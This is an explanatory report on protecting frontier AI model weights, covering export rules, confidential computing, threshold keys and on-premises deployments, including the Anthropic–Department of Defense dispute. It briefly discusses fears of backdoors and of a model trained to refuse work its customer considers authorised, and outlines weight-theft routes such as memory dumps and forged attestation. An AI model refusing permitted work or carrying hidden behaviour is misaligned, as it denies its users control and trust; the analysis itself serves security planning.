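| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Weights of the most advanced closed models, as well as chips | Anyone exporting them | Never enforced; removed 19 November 2026 |
| Letters to Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including hosted access | Anthropic, and foreign nationals anywhere | In force 12 to 30 June 2026 |
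| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Advanced chips, and data centres that use them to serve certain foreign companies | Chip exporters and data centre operators | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The AI Diffusion Rule added a control on the weights of certain advanced models but exempted open-weight models (Thompson Hine, 2025). The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure California later used in SB 53. A related provision extended US control to some weights produced abroad with US technology. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists that provision among the parts now removed.

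Compliance with the AI Diffusion Rule was due to begin on 15 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The control stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it.

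The June 2026 restriction applied only to Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that a letter of 12 June required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that its other models stayed available.

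The letter treated access through an API as a controlled release, although hosted access gives the user no weights. Mayer Brown points out that BIS took the opposite view of cloud software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, when no technology or source code was transferred. A bill to give BIS explicit power over remote access was also before Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

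A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained restricted, although both are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A weights file shared by both products would therefore have had a different legal status depending on the product name. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A customer with employees in Canada had challenged the order in court, but lifting the order did not itself settle whether the department had the authority it claimed.

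The November 2026 rule controls processors, not weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a US measure of chip power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 processors. Sites that share work and replicate data as a single system count together, so an operator that links its data centres may cross the threshold without buying more chips.

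The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting conditions. According to Holland & Knight, it also covers the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exception. A developer planning a site in one of these countries could therefore need a licence to send the chips but not the weights.

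### Planning a cross-border move

No US export rule currently requires a licence for weights as a category. Older rules on embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and military uses may still apply, and the government can still restrict another company by letter, even though it lifted the June restriction. Mayer Brown also suggest that BIS could publish a general control once it has decided which technical features of a model concern it. The developer's lawyers should therefore check the rules before the approval and again on the day the key is due to leave.

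The developer also needs to know the nationality of everyone who will handle the weights at either end. Thiergart noted that a very high proportion of technical staff at US laboratories are not US citizens, some of whom their employers perhaps can't replace. If one of two key holders is a foreign national, a sudden order like the one in June could leave the destination with a file that nobody is allowed to decrypt. Each key holder should have a deputy whom such an order would not affect.

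A foreign borrower must also plan for policy changes. After the UK regained pre-release access to US models in October, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported. That agreement covered access for testing, but the warning applies even more to a copy of the weights, which the lender can't switch off from abroad. The loan contract should specify what happens if either country changes its rules. Destroying the key and the decrypted files on site is usually safer than sending the weights back, because returning them may itself be an export that needs a licence.

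## Serving a model from cloud providers' machines

Serving a popular model takes more processors than most developers own, so they rent machines from cloud companies and load the weights onto them. Someone other than the developer controls physical access to those machines, their cables and often the software the model runs on.

### How one model becomes hundreds of copies

When a service starts, its software loads the weights into the memory of the accelerators (processors built for AI), where they stay unchanged while the service runs (Jain, Go and Mahajan, *CloakLM*, 2026). A large model occupies a group of accelerators, and each group needs a complete copy. Nvidia's B200 accelerator has 183 GB of usable memory (Asad and Grunseid, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026). A server with eight of them has room for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits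 per parameter (500 GB) and for the conversations in progress. At 16 bits, the same model needs two servers.

Suppose a service uses 300 such servers in 12 regions, four regions with each of three cloud companies. At 4 bits per parameter, it has 300 copies in memory and probably 12 in storage, because each region needs a nearby file to restart its servers from. If the operator also keeps the file on every server's own disk to speed up restarts, there are 300 more copies, which, unlike those in memory, survive a power cut.

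Real services are spread out in much the same way. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a personal newsletter by elsiejang1, reports that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to work with all three major clouds: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with its own security design. When a customer tunes a model on Bedrock, the AWS service that offers several developers' models, AWS creates another copy, private to that customer.

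The servers in a region usually share a key and administrators, so the developer can record each region as one entry in its copy register, with the number of servers. If each of the 12 regions has an independent 1% yearly risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 11.4%. If a breach of one region would expose every region of the same cloud, there are only three separate targets, and the chance is about 3%. A thief who breaches a cloud may then be able to copy the weights from any of its four regions.

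### Who can read the copies

The answer depends on who runs the serving software.

| Arrangement | Who runs the software | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| Rented machines | The developer | The developer, and the cloud company through the layers below |
| Rented machines with confidential computing | The developer | The developer, and anyone who defeats the hardware protection |

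AWS's *Data protection* explains that Bedrock, a managed service, has one deployment account per model provider in every region where it operates. After a provider delivers a model, AWS copies the provider's "inference and training software" into these accounts. *Data protection* doesn't mention weights by name, but the model couldn't run there without them. The Bedrock team owns the accounts and the provider can't enter them, which keeps customers' prompts away from the provider.

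This arrangement also gives the cloud company some of the developer's powers. For some models, AWS itself stores prompts and answers to look for abuse and doesn't share them with the developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The developer can't inspect the accounts, so its register can record only what AWS reports.

On rented machines, the developer chooses the software and runs it with its own staff. The cloud company still controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical machine among customers. Cohere, a developer that sells hosted models, warns in its *Security Model* that without confidential computing the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host's memory.

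Contracts between developers and cloud companies are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't check what they permit. A contract should name the regions that may hold the weights and limit the use of the weights to serving the model. It should also cover backups and customers' tuned versions, which are easy to forget. The cloud company should report how many of its staff can read the weights, give notice of break-ins within hours, and prove deletion when the service ends. The contract can also require the company to warn the developer, where the law allows, if a government orders it to hand over the weights, but a company that holds only an encrypted copy has much less to hand over.

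Developers make some of their conditions public. In a security statement for its partnerships with governments, OpenAI warns that some advanced models may be too risky to deploy in certain environments, and promises reviews before deployment. A developer may reasonably decide to run its newest model in three regions and last year's in 12, though customers far from those three regions would wait longer for the newest model's answers.

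Ordinary encryption is not enough to protect weights on a cloud provider's machines. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists six controls for the weights of a deployed model, including restricted access, secure servers, and encryption in storage and transit, but none specifically covers the weights while a processor is using them. Holding the encryption key doesn't solve the problem either if the cloud provider can use it on request. For example, an Amazon Bedrock customer can choose its own key for a tuned model, but AWS then creates a grant that lets Bedrock use that key.

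### Separating the file from the key

Confidential computing lets the developer release the key only to a machine that has proved what it is running. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the main stages, which work roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts and signs the weights. It also prepares a small software image to serve them and records the image's hash.
2. The cloud company stores both files and starts the image in a confidential virtual machine, a section of the computer whose memory the host can't read.
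3. The main processor measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that leads back to the manufacturer. The accelerator signs a report about itself.
4. The developer's key service checks both signatures, the software hash and the firmware versions. It also checks that the reports contain a random number it has just sent, so the host can't reuse old ones.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the key so that only this virtual machine can open it, and sends it.
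6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection.

Steps 3 and 4 are the attestation. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* adds that attestation should be mutual, so the machine must also check who is sending it the key. If attestation fails, the cloud company has only a file it can't read.

In this design, the main processor decrypts the weights in its protected memory before they reach the accelerator. The processor therefore needs as much protection as the accelerator. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) makes the same point about an earlier Nvidia chip. In 2024 OpenAI proposed a stricter arrangement, in which weights stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the accelerator, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. The draft SL5 standard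 has the same goal. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, still depend on the main processor for memory isolation and checking code.

The largest developers support confidential inference, though it is unclear how much of their public service uses it. Anthropic presents it as a way to protect both its weights and its users' data. Gekker and colleagues reported in July 2026 that OpenAI was working on such systems with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70% chance that both developers will launch private clouds of this kind by mid-2027. One person's forecast is weak evidence, but the post also points out that a thief would have to break the same protections that keep users' prompts private, so the developer would have two reasons to maintain them.

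### What the hardware stops and what it doesn't

If the protection works, a cloud administrator can't copy the weights from memory, and neither can another customer who breaks into the hypervisor. A stolen backup is unreadable. If someone adds code for copying out the weights to the image, the image's hash changes and the key service doesn't release the key.

The protection is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models, the lists of attacks a product is meant to withstand, exclude physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that makers of protected hardware have moved towards very low overhead, even when this weakens resistance to physical attack. A cloud company's technicians have physical access every day, and a state that can enter the building has it too.

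Sources also disagree on whether the hardware encrypts weights in the accelerator's memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does. Jain and colleagues write that the weights are in plain form there, protected by access controls, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Asad and Grunseid tested speed, not security, and the encrypted channels they measured are all connections between components. A developer should therefore assume that anyone who can probe the accelerator's memory directly can read the weights.

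Other weaknesses don't require opening the machine. Attestation shows which software is running, but an approved program can still have a flaw that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker may combine several individually authorised operations to get data out. If someone extracts a chip's signing key, a fake machine can pass attestation and receive the key that decrypts the weights.

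Confidential computing coverage is also uneven. According to elsiejang1, Google's own accelerators did not yet support it, so a developer using them would have needed other controls. Jain and colleagues note that the protection covers only one manufacturer's connected group of chips, which is at most a full rack. Traffic between racks needs separate encryption, and one unprotected machine in the group is enough to expose the weights.

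### What the protection costs

Wang, Waqas and Smith (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026) served two fairly small models on one Nvidia H100 with and without protection. Asad and Grunseid ran similar comparisons on newer B200s and included much larger models.

| Measured by | Hardware and work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
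| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s, large model, tuned software | About 1.5% to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, software as shipped | About 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10% to 13% |

The H100 figures are the share of normal output lost. Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% for the same tests because they divide the loss by the protected machine's output. Their figures are more useful for budgeting because they measure how much extra capacity the operator needs to serve the same traffic.

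Most of the spread comes from software. With protection on, each command to the accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid simulated one step of text generation with 181 separate commands, and protection raised its time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they recorded all the commands as a single package, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but report that Nvidia independently found low single-digit overheads.

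The effect of model size is less clear. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* gives an overhead below 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one, but Wang and colleagues measured a larger slowdown on the larger of their models. Their larger model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so fixed overhead may take up a larger share of its running time. A developer should test its own model with its own software before ordering machines.

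Suppose the 300-server service costs $200 million a year and protection cuts each region's yearly risk of theft from 1% to 0.5%. The yearly chance of at least one theft across 12 independent regions then falls from 11.4% to 5.8%. At a security value of $1 billion, this reduces expected loss by about $55 million a year. Protection is clearly worthwhile if it requires 3% more machines, at $6 million a year, and still worthwhile if it requires 21% more, at $42 million. At a security value of $500 million, only the tuned version, which requires 3% more machines, would pay for itself.

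The protection also makes the service harder to maintain. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual tools for timing and profiling an accelerator turn off in protected mode because they could leak the contents of its memory. Engineers should therefore diagnose most performance problems on an unprotected machine running a model that isn't secret.

### Research on protecting weights in use

CloakLM, published in June 2026, is a software defence against thieves who read an accelerator's memory, or the data on the connection to it, from outside the serving software. Serving software normally puts the weights in long, orderly blocks, so a thief with a raw copy of the memory can work out where each layer begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their pieces across the memory. It also fills the connection with meaningless traffic, which slows a thief's copying.

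Jain and colleagues tested the defence by attacking their own machines. Without it, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time. With the extra traffic, extracting 48 GB took more than eight minutes instead of about 45 seconds. They measured no slowdown in text generation, but loading the model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. If that rate held for a 500 GB model, each restart would take about nine minutes longer.

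CloakLM doesn't encrypt anything and is meant only to make theft harder. It also relies on the host's operating system and hypervisor being trustworthy, so it offers no protection from a cloud administrator who controls them. The eight-hour test was short compared with the years a state could spend on a stolen memory dump. The researchers also only simulated the attack on the connection, using a small network of the type used for images instead of a language model. CloakLM seems useful as a layer on top of confidential computing, particularly because it needs no new hardware.

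Gekker and colleagues describe a more ambitious device, the secure weight module. It would store the weights and do all the calculations inside one tamper-resistant case, with no operating system and no command for reading the weights out. If someone opened the case, the module would erase its secrets. This would address the physical attacks that current products don't cover, but the complete device is probably several years away. The target is a slowdown below 10%, but there is no finished module to test. The module would only answer prompts, so the developer would still need other machines for training, and someone could still use its answers for distillation.

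### Threshold keys

The key service is now the most attractive target, since whoever controls it can unlock every stored copy. A threshold key divides that power among several holders, so a set number of them must cooperate to unlock a copy. The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing.

A small example shows how it works. The secret is 7, and all calculations use remainders after division by the prime number 11. The person creating the shares picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

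f(x) = 7 + 3x

The line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 13 and 16. The three holders receive the remainders after division by 11, which are 10, 2 and 5.

Any two shares determine the line. From the first share to the second, the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 in this arithmetic, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third shares give a slope of 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from the second share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which also equals 7. From the first share to the third, the value changes by −5, which equals 6, over two steps, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

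A person with only one share learns nothing about the secret. The holder of the share 10 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10, and each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope. Real systems use a prime larger than any possible key. Those that require three holders instead of two replace the line with a curve that has an x² term.

The number required determines which failure is more likely. Suppose each of three holders has an independent 1% chance of losing its share to a thief, and an independent 1% chance of being unavailable when someone needs the key:

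| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that absences block the key |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| Any 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Requiring two of three shares is a good compromise if the holders are separate. If they all store their shares in the same cloud account, one break-in exposes all three.

The shares also have to be combined on some machine, and an ordinary computer would expose the whole key. Each holder should therefore check the serving machine's attestation itself, then send its share encrypted so that only that machine can read it. Whoever created the shares must destroy the original key, or splitting the key achieves very little.

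### Dividing control between companies or states

Threshold keys could let several organisations share control of a model that none of them should be able to start alone. Gekker and colleagues suggest that secure weight modules could support agreements between states by making it possible to verify commitments about a model's deployment and access. They leave open who would create, hold and replace the keys. Scher and Thiergart discuss protected hardware that runs only code two governments have both approved, and data centres that all parties trust not to leak secrets.

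Adding threshold keys to such plans could give arrangements like these:

| Share holders | Rule | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and cloud company | Both | Either unlocking the cloud's stored copy alone | The developer has other copies |
| Three companies that trained a model together | Any two | One partner starting the model alone | Two can exclude the third |
| Two states | Both | Either starting the model without the other | Either can block it |
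| Three states | Any two | One state starting the model alone | Two can form an alliance |

A serious objection to threshold keys is that they control only who can start the model. Once the holders have released their shares, the weights sit in memory in usable form, and a thief who breaks into the machine can take them without a key. A service that runs day and night is therefore exposed almost all the time. Threshold keys still protect backups and disks, and they prevent anyone from starting the encrypted model on an unapproved machine. They are better suited to an old model in escrow, which nobody is running.

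The holders can reduce the problem by granting permissions that expire quickly. For example, the approved software could shut down and clear its memory unless enough holders renew their consent every 24 hours. This lets them stop a machine that still runs the approved software, but it can't recall weights that someone has already copied. For states, the host country is the greatest concern, since it controls the building. Scher and Thiergart think that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, but that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. Two states could therefore post inspectors and cameras at a shared site, though each would have to accept the other's staff there.

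A partner that trained the model and kept a checkpoint has an even simpler way around the arrangement, because it can use that copy without the threshold key. Shared control therefore has to begin during training, with every checkpoint encrypted under the shared key from the first save. If the partners agreed to it only after training, they would need proof that all earlier copies were gone, and deletion checks can't provide that.

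The other major objection is that one absent party can stop everyone else. A company may go bankrupt or lose its share, or a government may forbid it to cooperate, with only a few days' notice. A two-of-three rule still works when one holder is absent, but it gives no holder a veto. A state that would join only if it could block any use it opposed would insist on unanimity, and would then have to accept that its rival could switch the model off.

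Routine restarts in a large service would become difficult if people had to approve each one. If the 300 servers each restart once a month, the holders receive ten requests a day. They can automate their replies for software and regions they have already approved, and keep human decisions for changes to that list. The automated services are online and open to attack, so each holder should run its own, preferably with different software. The holders also need a rule for outages. If permission lasts 24 hours and two holders' systems fail for two days, every server will shut down. A week's permission would keep the service running, but a holder who objects could wait up to a week for the objection to take effect.

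Replacing a holder takes more work than issuing a new share, because the departing company may keep its old share, which still works with other old shares. The remaining holders should encrypt the stored weights with a new key, split that key into new shares, and destroy every copy of the weights encrypted with the old key.

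## Customers and governments that run their own copy

Some customers don't want to send their requests to the cloud. A bank or a defence ministry may ask the developer of a closed model, whose weights are not public, to install it on machines in the customer's own building. The developer then has a copy of the weights in a place its staff may not be allowed to enter.

### Why hosted access may not be enough

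A customer may have data that it can't show to an outside company, but hosted access covers many of these cases. In June 2025, US authorities cleared Anthropic's Claude to handle the most sensitive kinds of unclassified government data in the cloud, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company whose records are no more sensitive than that probably doesn't need a copy, especially if confidential computing keeps the cloud company from reading its prompts. Classified data is different because governments keep it on separate networks.

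A ship at sea can't rely on an outside service, and neither can a laboratory that has deliberately cut its machines off from the internet (an air gap). These customers need a model on site, but a single server can handle requests from everyone on the isolated network, so most users never need access to the weights. These customers should also test whether an open-weight model can do the work, since its weights are already public and don't have to be kept secret.

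Other customers want their data to stay under their own country's law. Cirrascale, which sells private installations of Google's Gemini models, advertises that data never leaves the customer's infrastructure. A hosted service in a domestic data centre can also keep the data in the country, but if the owner is foreign, its government may order it to hand over the data it holds. Hosted access is enough if the customer's lawyers are satisfied with encryption that the host can't undo. If they insist that no foreign company may manage the machines, that also rules out some local installations.

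Customers now have more reason to fear being cut off. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company switched them off for every customer, while a usable local copy would have kept running. But a local copy doesn't protect a customer from its own government. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately. An agency running its own copy would have had to stop too. A contract with a second supplier helps in both situations without creating another copy that could be stolen.

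Sometimes a customer needs a different version of the model rather than its own copy. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service to the agency's work.

### Three forms of installation

A developer can deliver a sealed appliance, a machine that runs the model without letting the customer read the weights. The developer can also license a usable copy to a customer who runs it on ordinary servers, or supply the model to a government that runs it on an isolated network.

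| Form | Who can update it | Who can monitor its use | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed appliance, developer holds the keys | The developer, with the customer's help if there is an air gap | The customer, and the developer if the appliance is connected and the contract allows it | The customer at once; the developer by withholding the key |
| Licensed usable copy | The customer, using files from the developer | The customer | The customer |
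| Copy on an isolated government network | The government or its contractor | The government or its contractor | The government, or whoever runs the machines for it |

The appliance uses the same attestation and key release as a protected cloud machine, but an air gap weakens the developer's control over the key. A connected appliance can request the key each time it starts, and the developer can refuse. An air-gapped appliance can't send that request, so either the key stays inside its protected hardware or someone regularly carries in a renewal on a drive. If each renewal lasts 90 days and the developer stops issuing them on a random day, the model keeps running for another 45 days on average. This gives the customer some time to find a replacement. The expiry also limits how long a stolen appliance can run, provided nobody can turn back its clock.

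The appliance sits in the customer's building for years, and commercial confidential computing is not designed to protect against someone who opens the machine. The developer therefore needs seals, cameras and unannounced inspections, or a customer it has good reason to trust. But an appliance can still make an otherwise unacceptable request worth granting. In the earlier example of a sixth site, a usable copy with a 3% yearly risk of theft added $28.5 million a year in expected loss, for a benefit of $10 million. If an appliance cut that risk to 0.5%, again an illustrative figure, the expected loss would fall to about $4.8 million, leaving $5.2 million a year to pay for the machine and its protection.

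A licensed usable copy gives the customer the most freedom. The customer can fine-tune the model on its own data, study the internals and move the model to new hardware. An appliance need not allow any of this. But with a licensed copy, the developer's only protection is the contract, and a customer with $20 million in assets can't cover the loss from a $1 billion theft, however large the contractual penalty. Licensed copies are best suited to older models, whose security value has already fallen.

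Weights on an isolated government network may be better guarded than at any company. But the developer usually can't verify this, because its inspectors need security clearances and the government's permission to visit.

### What Google sells

Google lets customers run its closed Gemini models on their own premises through Google Distributed Cloud. Google Cloud describes the product as fully managed and says it comes in connected and air-gapped versions, ranging from a single server to hundreds of racks. Customers can buy the Nvidia Blackwell machines for it from Google or another seller.

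In the connected form, Gemini runs on hardware that Google manages inside the customer's data centre, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes confidential virtual machines and remote attestation based on Intel's SGX technology, which protect the weights and the customer's prompts while the model is running. The connected form is therefore close to a sealed appliance. It suits a customer who wants to keep data in the building, but does much less for one who fears losing access to Google, since Google still manages the machine.

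Cirrascale's version gives Google less control. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, an anonymous repost of a press report, quotes Cirrascale's Driggers as saying that either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware, and that it runs the complete model, weights included. According to the repost, the model also vanishes when someone unplugs the machine, which would make sense if the machine decrypts the weights only into memory. Buyers should have both points written into the contract rather than rely on a repost.

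TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, written before the launch, called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model that customers could run on their own premises. It reported that OpenAI and Anthropic did not support on-premises installation of their latest models. Both companies had made separate arrangements with the US government, though.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

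On 30 January, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US laboratory that works on nuclear weapons, announced that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series reasoning models on Venado, one of its supercomputers. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published the same day, adds that OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the deployment and that researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share the model. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

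Los Alamos National Laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network. The laboratory reported that by 28 August, OpenAI's o3 model was running there on Venado's own processors for national security research, so the model's weights must have been in a government computer's memory. Planned uses of the machine include studying how plutonium ages. Venado's 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips are probably more than enough to fine-tune a model as well as run it, though the laboratory's staff would need to be able to read the weights file.

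Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the laboratory's August report specifies who holds the weights or the decryption key, who installs new versions, or who can switch the model off. OpenAI's review gives it some influence over which projects use the model, but it is unclear how the company would stop a project it had rejected, or whether it would learn that the project had gone ahead.

The shared installation is a good example for other governments. Researchers at three laboratories can use one machine, so the weights are kept and guarded at one site instead of three.

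### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Much more is known about Anthropic's models on military systems, because the company and the US Department of Defense (which the government now calls the Department of War) have had to describe the arrangement in court. Since March 2025, the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic said in its March 2026 complaint that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Los Alamos is a Department of Energy lab, so its copy of o3 doesn't contradict this.

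In autumn 2025, the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides were still exchanging draft terms by email when the department designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026, which excluded it from contracts for national security systems.

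Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the government's original reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought its restrictions had been violated. He also warned of hidden biases and backdoors, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He thought the restrictions amounted to an operational veto. He later said Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

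Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector answered in sworn statements that the company only provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. They said that once the model is installed, Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users ask. The weights don't change on their own, and a new version has to replace the old one completely, after cloud providers and the department have tested it. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the program that records them can't intervene. The usage policy is purely contractual. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company made the same argument to a federal appeals court in Washington and denied having any kind of "kill switch".

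The government soon shifted its argument from the installed model to future ones. At a hearing in March, its lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic had no control after deployment, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. He argued that the company might manipulate later updates, but conceded there was no evidence it could install one without the department's consent. By the summer, the government said it was concerned that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it.

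Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the company undisputedly has no backdoor access to installed models, and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. It held that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design the model to refuse work that the department considered authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), and on this view the company's good intentions made no difference.

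Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

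### What the filings reveal about control

Anthropic's evidence about a remote off switch is much stronger than the government's. Anthropic described the technical arrangement in detail, and the government produced nothing to contradict it. The memo is also wrong about drift in an installed model, because the model's weights stay the same until someone replaces or retrains them.

The worry about future versions is better founded. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its argument applies fully to a hosted service, which the supplier can change overnight. A customer with an installed copy can keep the version it has tested, but still depends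 on the developer for improved versions. The copy will also refuse whatever requests the developer trained it to refuse.

The department tests each new model with prompts that imitate the department's real work. Tests based on prompts can miss a backdoor in any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect. A customer with a usable copy can also inspect the model's internals, and should do so before installation, while the older version is still running.

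Even though Anthropic lacks control of the model, the department may not have full control either. Contractors and cloud providers act as intermediaries, and whichever one runs the machines may be able to stop the model or copy the weights. A government that wants sole control has to find out which of these companies hold the weights and the decryption key.

The developer is in a weak position too. Anthropic considered two uses of its model unsafe, but it could neither see nor prevent them once the model was installed. A developer with such limits has to settle them before delivery. On 5 March, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days. With no access to those systems, Anthropic would have to take the department's word that the weights had been deleted.

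### Terms for a private copy

The licence should define a copy to include backups, compressed and fine-tuned versions, and adapters. It should prohibit using the model's answers to train a competing model. It also needs a rule for changes of ownership, because a rival could otherwise obtain the weights by buying the customer.

The dispute over exceptions suggests that a licence restricting certain uses should also specify in advance who can approve an exception and how quickly, or state that there are none. A commander can't wait for a company's executives to answer the telephone, and executives shouldn't have to judge a military operation during a call. Neither side should be able to change the permitted uses before the licence ends without the other's consent.

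The customer will want a guaranteed period to switch suppliers if the relationship fails. Six months, the period the US government gave itself, is a reasonable starting point. During that time, the customer keeps its current version and protects it as before.

The developer and customer can use the checklist below for any of the three forms. If they can't complete a row, the developer should keep the key until they can, or offer a sealed appliance or hosted access instead.

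| Item | What to agree in writing | What to check before releasing the key |
|---|---|---|
| Security level at the site | A level at least as high as the developer requires for its own copies of the model, with backups included | An independent inspector has confirmed the level recently |
| Named custodian | One person, with a deputy, who answers for every copy, including those at contractors | Both people have signed, and the copy register lists them |
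| Limits on copying | The number of usable copies, the machines that may hold them, and a ban on passing them on | A test copy to an unapproved machine fails and sets off an alert |
| Update duty | A deadline for installing security fixes, time for the customer's tests, and a date for removing the old version | The customer has rehearsed an update and a return to the old version |
| Audit right | Who may inspect, at what notice, and which logs they may read | The inspectors already have any security clearances they need |
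| End date | A fixed date, the conditions for renewal, and the transition period if either side withdraws | The customer has a plan for working without the model |
| Proof of deletion | Destruction of the keys, wiping of every machine that held decrypted weights, and a witness from outside the customer's team | The customer has deleted a dummy file and failed to restore it from any backup |

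## Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can hold a usable copy. The licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has little power to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence prohibited it. A developer can't undo publication, but if it waits, it can still publish later.

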